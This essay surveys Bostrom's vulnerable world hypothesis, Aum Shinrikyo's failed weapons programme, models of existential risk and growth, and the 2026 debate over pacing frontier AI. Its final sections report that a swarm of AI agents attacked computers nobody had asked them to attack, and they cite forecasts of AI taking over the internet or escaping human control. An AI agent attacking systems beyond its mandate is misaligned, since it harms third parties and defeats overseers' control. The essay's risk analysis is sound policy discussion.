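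Nuclear physics does not allow easy nukes, but nobody could have known that in advance. A calculation by Nielsen makes them seem less far-fetched. A one-kiloton explosion releases about 4 trillion joules, and that much electricity costs on the order of $50,000. The American B83 bomb was cheaper still, at roughly $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 prices, including development. Nuclear weapons are rare because of the plutonium or enriched uranium they require, not the cost of energy, and no law of nature guarantees a similar obstacle for every other weapon.

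In Bostrom's precise wording, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
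- People and states have diverse motives. Many of them pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

No disaster of the twentieth century reached Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half the required share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world output by 15 per cent at most. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would justify drastic remedies, and people might accept such remedies to prevent a disaster much smaller than extinction. His hypothesis could therefore be true even if no invention could cause human extinction. He also describes a version for existential catastrophe but does not focus on it.

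He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and says only that it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not necessarily doomed, since the world might leave the semi-anarchic condition in time.

It is hard to see what evidence could settle the matter. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a Friendly World Hypothesis, which says that any technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even with today's weak policing and governance. A cheap invention that killed everyone would count against the friendly view, but it would not prove that disaster had been nearly inevitable. Nielsen thinks people fall back on intuitions from their training, which can fail badly. Admiral William Leahy, for example, was an expert in explosives, and he insisted in 1945 that the atomic bomb would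 never go off.

The argument about human survival does not need the full hypothesis, only new dangers that could be worse than nuclear war.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which an invention could devastate civilisation. He numbers them 0, 1, 2a and 2b.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Main remedies he discusses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | So many people have the means that some of them will want to use it | Easy nukes | Preventive policing in every country |
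| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to use a devastating capability | Safe first strike | Global governance |
| 2b | Many people gain from actions that each do slight harm | Worse global warming | Global governance, with closer policing where the actions are hard to see |
| 0 | Well-meaning people overlook a hidden danger | Surprising strangelets | Caution by whoever goes first, provided that others do not rush in afterwards |

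In a type 1 case, the easier a weapon is to make, the less harm each use has to do to destroy civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a disease that would kill billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

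For type 2a, Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which both sides could track missile submarines, nuclear weapons were easier to destroy, and nobody could detect a launch. Whoever struck first might then have escaped retaliation. Part of this may have come close to reality. He quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a time when the navy knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. Greed could also be an incentive to attack, since conquest might become profitable again if new technology made land or raw materials much more valuable.

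If the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, the world could have faced 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C. That is a type 2b case, in which nobody intends harm and no single driver or factory owner makes a noticeable difference. Bostrom also considers chlorofluorocarbons, industrial gases that damaged the ozone layer and are also powerful greenhouse gases. They might have done great delayed harm if industry had found uses for them on a far larger scale.

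In the strangelet scenario, the type 0 example, a high-energy physics experiment starts a process that turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible. Bostrom thinks that if such an experiment did go wrong, the cause would more likely be a mistake in the calculation than extraordinarily bad luck. The Manhattan Project scientists relied on a similar calculation when they concluded that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom reserves type 0 for honest misjudgement. If developers know of a risk but go ahead because they fear a rival will get there first, he classes the case as type 2a. He thinks this could happen in a race to build superintelligence.

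Historical evidence is stronger for some of the four types than for others. Governments have faced pressure to strike first, and many small emitters are warming the planet, though the warming has not yet reached Bostrom's threshold. But no one has found a weapon of mass destruction that is easy to make, and no experiment has had worldwide effects that its designers overlooked.

### The arithmetic of wide access

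The reason to fear type 1 inventions is mainly arithmetical. Suppose each actor who is able to cause a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, and that they all act independently. With *n* such actors, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*n*.

| Capable actors | Chance in one year | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0009% | 0.09% |
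| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |

Giving this power to a thousand trustworthy-seeming people may be an acceptable risk for a year, but giving it to a million is not. The row for nine actors, the number of nuclear-armed states, also shows a limit of the formula. Few people would put the yearly chance of nuclear war below one in 100,000, because fear or error is more likely to drive states to war than a rare wish to destroy. Each state also contains more than one actor. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that for much of the Cold War, American leaders delegated the authority to launch nuclear weapons several ranks down the chain of command.

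Well-meaning people can also cause harm. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", in which one mistaken person in a well-meaning group is enough to do so. If 20 laboratories each discover the same dangerous method, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. In 1979 an American magazine, *The Progressive*, published an article on the secrets of the hydrogen bomb, although the government had gone to court to stop it. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, believed that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from criticism.

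People's motives are also not independent of one another. Bostrom expects the first attack to inspire others by making the idea familiar, but an attack could also frighten governments into stopping the next one. The formula also combines the wish to destroy with the ability to succeed. If a million people have access to a weapon and one in a million tries to use it each year, the yearly chance of destruction is 63 per cent if every attempt works but only 1 per cent if one attempt in 100 does, so it is important to know how often determined groups fail.

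### What Aum Shinrikyo could not do

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war and tried to obtain the weapons for one. It had hundreds of millions of dollars, thousands of followers and some trained scientists. In March 1995 its members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Bostrom says the group also sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

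The programme largely failed as an attempt at mass destruction. The group tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill as a result, and one of its anthrax strains was a harmless vaccine strain. Its large sarin factory never worked properly, and the gas it used on the underground was impure and badly dispersed. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), emphasise how much practical skill such work takes beyond what a scientist can learn from books. The leaders made the work harder by trusting only a small inner circle and by rushing.

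The case is mixed evidence about Bostrom's assumption. It shows that people with money and scientific training can want mass destruction, but also that wanting it and having access to published science were not enough to achieve it in the 1990s. Police intervention is not an obvious explanation for the failure, because the group had already killed people with sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, nine months before the Tokyo attack.

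Such groups are rare, so the danger depends mostly on how likely they are to succeed. Bostrom mentions two, Aum and al-Qaeda, which is about one every 15 years since 1995, though two cases are far too few for a reliable rate. If each group had a one-in-100 chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe, the annual risk would be about 0.07 per cent. If better tools raised that chance to one half, the annual risk would be over 3 per cent, even if no more people wanted a catastrophe. Aum's failure is therefore reassuring only while the skills it lacked remain hard to acquire or replace.

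### Protective inventions and fragile systems

Inventions change how dangerous other inventions are. The simplest version of the urn leaves this out, because each ball's colour is fixed before anyone draws it. Nielsen points out that fire is much less of a threat in a city with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building laws, and that whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. A discovery that would devastate one society might therefore do only minor harm in another.

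Bostrom accepts much of this. He says a vulnerability opens when someone finds a dangerous technology and closes when protection becomes affordable. He also suggests picturing elastic bands between the balls, so that drawing one pulls others along. But an antidote does not guarantee safety. A vaccine has to reach billions of people in time to protect them from a virus that an attacker may need to release only once.

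New inventions can also make civilisation easier to destroy, even if each is useful. David Manheim's *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (2018) proposes this as a fifth kind of vulnerability. Farming once needed iron, a blacksmith and draught animals, but an efficient modern farm may depend on satellites, specialised chips, financial markets and distant computers that analyse its data. If those computers fail, the farmer may no longer know how much to water the crops, and deliveries of animal feed may stop too.

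Such dependence would become catastrophic only if three things happened. First, nobody would notice or correct the growing fragility until it was irreversible. Second, people would be unable to return to simpler systems because other systems had come to depend on the new ones. Third, failures would be rare enough for engineers to add several more layers after the margin of safety had gone. Manheim argues that small failures are useful because they make people look for weaknesses and pay to fix them, so a lack of failures can be dangerous even though it looks like a sign of safety.

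Ordinary incentives make all this plausible, because a company can lose no more than everything it owns, even if its failure ruins many others, and so will tend to spend too little on the reliability of the whole system. Manheim concludes that ever-smaller shocks will eventually be enough to cause complete collapse, but this depends on people continuing to favour efficiency over robustness in at least one vital system. Fault-tolerant computer networks are a counterexample to this trend, and he acknowledges that better simulations could reveal hidden dependencies. He also doubts that even a near-complete collapse of food supplies would directly kill everyone, though he fears that fighting over the remaining food could make the collapse worse.

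Manheim does not think his hypothesis contradicts Bostrom's, since both dangers could exist. However, the remedies differ, because police who can stop every terrorist would not prevent a food system from failing on its own.

### Does defence catch up with attack?

A more optimistic objection is that better technology may eventually help defenders more than attackers. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue this in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They find that when both sides invest more in several kinds of conflict, the extra investment favours attack at first and defence later.

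Suppose, for example, that a program has 100 security flaws, and that an attacker and a defender each have the same chance, *p*, of independently finding any particular flaw. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender misses, so the expected number of usable flaws is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*). When both sides have poor tools and *p* is 10 per cent, that number is 9. Better tools that raise *p* to 50 per cent increase it to 25. But it falls back to 9 at 90 per cent and to about one at 99 per cent, because the defender finds nearly everything that the attacker finds.

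The same model shows why this may not be enough. With *p* at 99 per cent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one usable flaw remains. That hardly matters if each flaw lets a thief into one account, but it matters a great deal if a single flaw could cause a catastrophe. The model also assumes that a defender who finds a flaw can fix it everywhere at once. Companies can send out a software update in hours, but nobody can update human immune systems that quickly.

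Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which defence has not caught up. After eight decades, no country can reliably stop a large missile attack, and an attacker can add warheads and decoys more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors. Deterrence has prevented such attacks instead, but it does not work on someone who doesn't mind dying. Garfinkel and Dafoe give good reason to reject the assumption that progress always favours attackers. However, they do not show that defence will win in biology or any other particular field, and even where it eventually does, the world must first survive the period when attackers have the advantage.

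### No black ball so far

The simplest objection is that people have made countless inventions and none has destroyed civilisation. Bostrom replies that humanity has not been particularly careful and has "just been lucky". This goes further than his own view that the hypothesis is an open question, because humanity needed no luck if no possible technology destroys civilisation by default.

The record is still weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because as many inventions may follow as have already been made. Suppose people have made 1,000 major inventions without a black ball. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to inventions instead of years, gives a chance of only one in 1,002 that the next will be black. But the chance of getting through another 1,000 without one is 1,001/2,001, or about 50 per cent.

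The rule also wrongly treats all inventions alike. Nielsen notes that even medium-scale destruction was extremely difficult for most of history. The safety of ploughs and printing presses is little evidence that engineered viruses are safe. The relevant sample is the much shorter list of inventions since the 1940s that could affect the whole planet, which already includes nuclear weapons. Some groups have also suffered catastrophe from technology that others invented. Bostrom gives the example of European mastery of ocean travel and distant warfare, which devastated the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

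According to a related argument, if some easily made substance could destroy the world, nature would have produced it by chance over billions of years. Nielsen replies that chance could have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of molecules. Scientists who understand chemistry can search for a dangerous arrangement directly. Although nature's long record is good evidence about processes that happen often without human help, it is weak evidence about things that only design is likely to produce.

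### Four routes to safety

Bostrom sees four possible ways to make the world safe if the hypothesis is true. People could restrict technological development, change the range of human motives, police individuals far more effectively, or establish effective global governance.

Bostrom thinks a complete halt to invention is hardly realistic and would be an enormous loss. Von Neumann also rejected prohibition, which he thought contrary to the whole spirit of industrial civilisation, and put his hope in a long series of small, correct decisions. Bostrom is more favourable to selective restraint. For instance, he would discourage research on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for easier bomb-making. He also wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangers they protect against. This can provide more time, but it cannot solve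 the problem if there is no adequate defence against a weapon.

Changing people's motives is even less promising against easy weapons. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would reduce the type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation. It might take hundreds, each destroying a city, or just one. Halving their number helps only if the number required falls between the new total and the old one, an interval of about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the number required could lie anywhere within a range of three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely, the chance of it falling in that interval is 10 per cent for three powers and 5 per cent for six.

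Goodwill could do more when only a few governments have the weapon. Bostrom remarks that a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that got on as well as Finland and Sweden. Goodwill would do little against a type 2b danger. He suspects that half the world's population would take a harmful action if it saved them even 1 per cent of their income. If people became altruistic enough to resist until the saving reached 2 per cent, that would prevent only disasters where the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent.

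That leaves policing and global governance. To show what nearly perfect policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings and alerts human officers, who can question the wearer or send police. The system would also monitor the officers and blur intimate images. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

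Policing of this kind could stop a lone attacker but not a government that wanted to strike first. Bostrom thinks preventing a first strike requires a global institution that can settle the most serious disputes between states and enforce the result, for example by ordering states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and accept thorough inspections. The institution could also compel reluctant governments to police their own citizens, since a pandemic could start in a single country without controls.

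He doubts that governments could build all this after a danger became obvious. A scientific journal might publish a discovery, and the following week a blogger might explain how to turn it into a weapon, which would leave days or hours to react. International agreements usually take years. Both superpowers recognised the danger of nuclear war, yet achieved only limited disarmament over several decades, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms. Governments did protect the ozone layer through the Montreal Protocol, but the chemicals involved were much easier to give up than weapons.

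### When the remedy is a danger too

Universal surveillance and a powerful world authority could themselves cause a catastrophe. Governments have killed tens of millions of their own citizens through massacre and famine, with far weaker tools than Bostrom's surveillance tags. A world government would also have no foreign rivals to defeat it and no neighbours to take in refugees. Bostrom acknowledges that a harmful ideology or interest group might capture such a government and permanently prevent alternatives from being tried. He also admits that even a surveillance system kept on standby for emergencies would make tyranny easier to establish.

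He says only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason for stronger policing and governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Critics sometimes treat the panopticon as his recommendation, but he says he has not weighed this reason against those on the other side.

The comparison depends heavily on which disasters are permanent. Suppose dangerous inventions have a 10 per cent chance of devastating civilisation this century, and universal surveillance would remove nine tenths of that risk but have a 5 per cent chance of producing a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Surveillance would then prevent 9 percentage points of risk and add 5, which would favour it if the two outcomes were equally bad. But if humanity would recover from 19 out of 20 such devastations, surveillance would prevent less than half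 a percentage point of existential risk and still add 5. These numbers are invented, and the comparison might go the other way for a weapon that could kill everyone. But the example shows that Bostrom's threshold, which includes disasters that humanity could recover from, is too low to justify a remedy that might be irreversible.

Stronger control at home might also make wars between states worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their populations. If universal surveillance gave rival governments still more power over their people but no way to settle disputes, it could increase the danger from war even as it reduced the risk of terrorism.

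Nielsen asks whether surveillance could be built with strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic plans but leave ordinary liberties intact. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet companies like it seem to have done relatively little harm to individuals. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because Apple has competitors, answers to courts and cannot imprison anyone. Bostrom suggests a system that several independent bodies would have to unlock together and that would reveal only the information each decision required, but neither his proposal nor Nielsen's has been worked out in detail.

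More limited measures avoid most of these dangers. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of selling the machines to anyone. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work with the most dangerous germs and pay for better air filters and earlier detection of outbreaks. These steps would further hinder a group like Aum Shinrikyo, though they would not stop a weapon that anyone could make from household materials.

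## Does faster progress raise or lower the total risk?

Slowing invention would allow more time to set up safeguards, and even modest ones, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, take years. But the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slowing down can also increase the total risk, because the world already contains technologies that could destroy it. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises existential risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

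The argument has changed across versions. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, modelled an economy in which inventors could work on either consumer goods or safety, and greater consumption brought greater danger. In an intermediate version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) treated technology itself as the source of danger and calculated the effect of speeding up all of it. The 2025 version focuses on finding the safest speed, and criticizes earlier studies for treating a society that stops inventing as perfectly safe.

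### Less time in danger

The hazard rate, δ, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Summing the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative risk, *X*:

*X* = ∫ δ d*t*, and the chance of survival is e^(−*X*).

If the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year for 100 years, *X* is 0.1 and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 per cent.

Now suppose that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, *A*. A society that moves through a dangerous level twice as fast spends half as long there, so the same integral can run over technology instead of time:

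*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / (speed at *A*) d*A*.

If people make the same technological advances in 10 years instead of 100, *X* falls to 0.01 and the chance of catastrophe to about 1 per cent. This is state risk, which accumulates for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. Faster progress may look more dangerous to people at the time because each new hazard arrives sooner.

Stopping technological progress for good would be fatal in the long run. At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 5,000 is below 1 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the dangers of biotechnology again.

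The argument that faster progress lowers the total risk assumes that the hazard eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, a catastrophe will happen however fast progress is, and acceleration may only make it happen sooner. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes such a case, in which nobody reduces the danger from advanced AI and the hazard keeps rising as consumption grows.

The answer also depends on how far ahead one looks. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* points out that stagnation might be better if risk is low today but progress would lead through a period of high risk. Suppose the present risk of catastrophe is 0.01 per cent a year, and getting through the peak would carry a 50 per cent risk. Stagnation would take about 7,000 years to accumulate the same risk. Someone who cares about the next million years should still want to get through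 the peak eventually, but could reasonably spend a few centuries preparing.

### Why a richer society might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the hazard to fall because people give up more for safety as they get richer. Pollution in some countries rose with early industry and then fell once voters could afford to clean it up, a pattern economists call an environmental Kuznets curve. Existential risk might follow the same path.

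In the 2024 model, a planner decides each year what fraction *x* of possible consumption *A* to allow. The hazard is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β, so new technology raises it and restraint lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume β is larger than α, so a society could always reduce the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all its new wealth on safety.

Whether the planner does so soon enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1.5, the wellbeing lost by giving up 1 per cent of income is about 29 per cent smaller once income has doubled. The future also becomes more worth protecting, so the planner accepts rising risk at first and later cuts consumption to reduce it. Long-run survival is possible in this model only if γ is greater than 1, as several economic studies suggest it is.

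In an illustrative example of their model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year today that starts to fall in about 25 years. Under these assumptions, humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65 per cent, and a sudden leap of ten years in technology would raise it by only about 0.7 percentage points. If the present hazard is that low, a decade of extra progress does little for survival, even under assumptions that favour speed.

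The model's least realistic assumption is a single planner for the whole world. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of the paper's 2020 version, a commenter relays Carl Shulman's objection that the paper treats policy on existential risk as one worldwide decision that maximises wellbeing. Real governments compete, and a country with a tenth of the world's people pays the whole cost of its own safety measures but gets only about a tenth of the benefit. It will therefore reject many measures whose benefits to the world exceed their cost. Wealth alone does not solve that problem. The nuclear powers were much richer in 1986 than in 1950, and they had far more warheads.

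The philosopher David Thorstad also objected that the 2020 version treated consumption as the source of risk, when technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*. The later model lets technology raise the hazard directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it withstands his criticism. The later model still assumes that someone chooses safety on everyone's behalf.

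### When speed itself is dangerous

Transition risk is the danger that comes from taking a new technological step, regardless of how long the world then stays at that stage. The first test of a new bomb carries this risk, and so does the first run of an AI model more capable than any before it. If ten future experiments each carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total chance is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 per cent, whether people run them over a year or a century. With the risk per experiment fixed, people can lower the total only by giving up some of the experiments.

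Haste does harm if it makes each step riskier. Let *v* be the speed of progress relative to today's. State risk falls in proportion to 1/*v*, because people spend less time at each level. If the risk of each step grows in proportion to *v*, then

*X* = *a*/*v* + *b* × *v*,

where *a* and *b* are the state risk and the transition risk at today's speed. The table takes *a* = 0.1, as in the example of 0.1 per cent a year for a century, and *b* = 0.001.

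| Speed | State risk | Transition risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.1 | 0.001 | 9.6% |
| 10 times | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.0% |
| 100 times | 0.001 | 0.1 | 9.6% |

The safest speed here is ten times today's. But if *b* were also 0.1, the safest speed would be today's, and doubling or halving it would raise the chance of catastrophe from 18 to 22 per cent. Nobody has measured *b* for AI or biotechnology, so a government cannot use the formula to decide whether to speed up.

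The business newsletter 2PM, in *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026), concludes from the model that people should outrun risk instead of waiting. This overlooks a passage it quotes from the 2025 text, in which faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. The safest growth rate can then be finite, and it may be below the present rate, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

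### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. By the first calculation above, this would cut the total risk from 9.5 per cent to 1 per cent. But the benefit disappears if faster progress raises the yearly risk tenfold, since 1 per cent a year for ten years also comes to about 9.5 per cent.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that faster progress would cause trouble because research would speed up while human deliberation would not. To illustrate this, it imagines the past century happening ten times as fast. In this scenario, the United States bombs Hiroshima about three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has about 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum from Khrushchev, and Arkhipov has less than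 an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, took part in the deliberations during the Cuban missile crisis. He later wrote that if the advisers had had only 24 hours to decide, they would have chosen a quite different course with far greater risks. The record supports him, because most of them at first favoured attacking Cuba, unaware that the Soviets had battlefield nuclear weapons there.

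The compressed crisis is a thought experiment that probably overstates the danger. Faster research does not make ships sail faster or force leaders to answer letters within minutes, and AI might help officials check a warning or think through an opponent's choices. But slow decisions can matter even when nobody is in a hurry. Legislatures took years to regulate earlier technologies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

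Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this, acknowledging that their result holds only if an acceleration speeds up everything that affects the hazard. In one of their examples, the hazard is technology multiplied by a safety factor of (1 + *t*)^(−2), which improves with time but not with technology. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, *X* is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, *X* is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Treaties and inspectorates plausibly resemble that safety factor more than vaccines do, since their pace depends on negotiation and trust.

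### Protective technologies first

If some technologies reduce risk and others increase it, the order in which they arrive may matter more than the overall speed of progress. Differential development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the pace of all research would.

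Suppose a method for making a dangerous virus will arrive in 10 years and a reliable defence in 15, with a hazard of 2 per cent a year in between. The total risk over those five years is about 9.5 per cent. Doubling the speed of all research halves the gap and cuts the risk to 4.9 per cent. If only the defence arrives five years earlier, the gap closes and the risk disappears, but if only the method does, the risk rises to 18 per cent.

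*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that even several years of differential development could be quite valuable if AI that transforms the economy is near. Von Neumann, who rejected outright bans, observed that invention can hardly be separated from the science beneath it. This is also the main difficulty with choosing which technologies to develop first. For example, a program that predicts how mutations change a virus is useful to both a vaccine designer and an attacker.

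AI safety research can also speed up AI development. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, which brings in money to train a stronger one. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that regulators could detect large amounts of computing power and tell training from everyday use, but would find it harder to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable. A rule that required companies to spend more on safety might therefore lead to more capable systems sooner.

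### The case for pacing AI

The 2026 dispute over slowing AI is partly about whether companies would use the extra time well. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in AI capability so that safety work could keep up. Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

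Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside every leading company with employee-level access, democratic countries to coordinate limits on unchecked progress, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. He did not propose a halt. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He argued that an extra year or two of alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) could now greatly reduce the risk. His essay links to an open letter, also under the name "pacing the frontier", by employees of the leading laboratories.

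Gan's model shows how much depends on that research. It divides risk into the danger from models already in use, which continues during a pause, and the danger of advancing to stronger ones, which stops. A short pause reduces total risk if

safety knowledge gained per month × hazard still ahead > monthly hazard of standing still.

Gan takes the numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group judges that, at full speed, AI would go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that humans irreversibly lose control. At the start, the left side of the inequality is about 0.12 and the right side about 0.002, so a pause is clearly worthwhile. With the usual share of computing power going to safety, a pause stops being worthwhile after about month 16, when the models in use are already dangerous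 and little of the danger is still to come.

If a company paused for 12 months at the start and moved the computing power it used for capability research to safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 15 per cent. But if safety research achieved nothing, one rule that slowed development by a year would raise the chance by 5.4 percentage points, because people would be exposed to dangerous models for longer. These figures depend on the forecasters' judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. The more dependable finding is that the same delay can lower or raise the risk, depending on what people learn during it.

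Delay also prolongs every other danger that AI might have helped to remove. The added risk of nuclear extinction looks small. Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 over a century is about one in 100,000 a year, so a year's delay would reduce the combined risk if it lowered the risk from AI by more than that. With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's total hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the delay would have to lower the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. Both thresholds are low for anyone who thinks AI carries a risk of several per cent and that safety research works. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is negligible will see only the harms of delay, including later cures for diseases.

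### Objections to slowing down

Many opponents of slowing AI development fear that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are 6 to 7 months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would wait about six months longer to learn from it. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but, according to ChinaTalk, probably not eliminate it. The estimate is uncertain, especially if Chinese laboratories could steal unreleased models, but it weakens the assumption that a rival would keep its speed if the leader slowed down.

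Other critics distrust the people who would set the pace. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei says much about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He adds that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and keep competitors out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suspects commercial motives, since spending billions in a race to build the largest models may not be the best sales pitch.

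A rule that benefits a company can also be good for the public, so a company's motive for supporting a rule doesn't show whether the rule is a good one. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer, because an agency that can block AI training has great power over a very valuable technology. Amodei's proposal would exempt small competitors by applying only to the leading companies, but it would not restrain the agency.

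### Since October 2026

Google has kept up its pace, with four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. It also reports that Logan Kilpatrick of Google spoke in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

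That month Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a common measure of progress that the leading laboratories could use to set a speed limit. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) explains that he would use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Laboratories would agree not to pass a chosen score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not directly measure performance on the tasks people care about, and that better reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its score. A company could therefore keep to the limit and still build a much more dangerous model. He did not say what the first limit should be.

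On 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. He proposed a waiting period during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the period would last 60 to 90 days and that a qualified agency could extend it. It also reports that he wants regulators to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without corresponding safety improvements, though he does not specify the thresholds.

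The waiting period is meant to reduce transition risk by giving people time to study one model before it helps build the next. Other work could continue during that time, and the period's value depends on whether 90 days is enough to find a hidden fault. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have moved to alignment, security and related work, and that more than 100 others will join them. Freedom Bunker reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

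UA.News reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller internal research, which will make up for some of the delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, but six weeks is much less than the year or two that he said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes Amodei from the opposite side to Le Pogam, complaining in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

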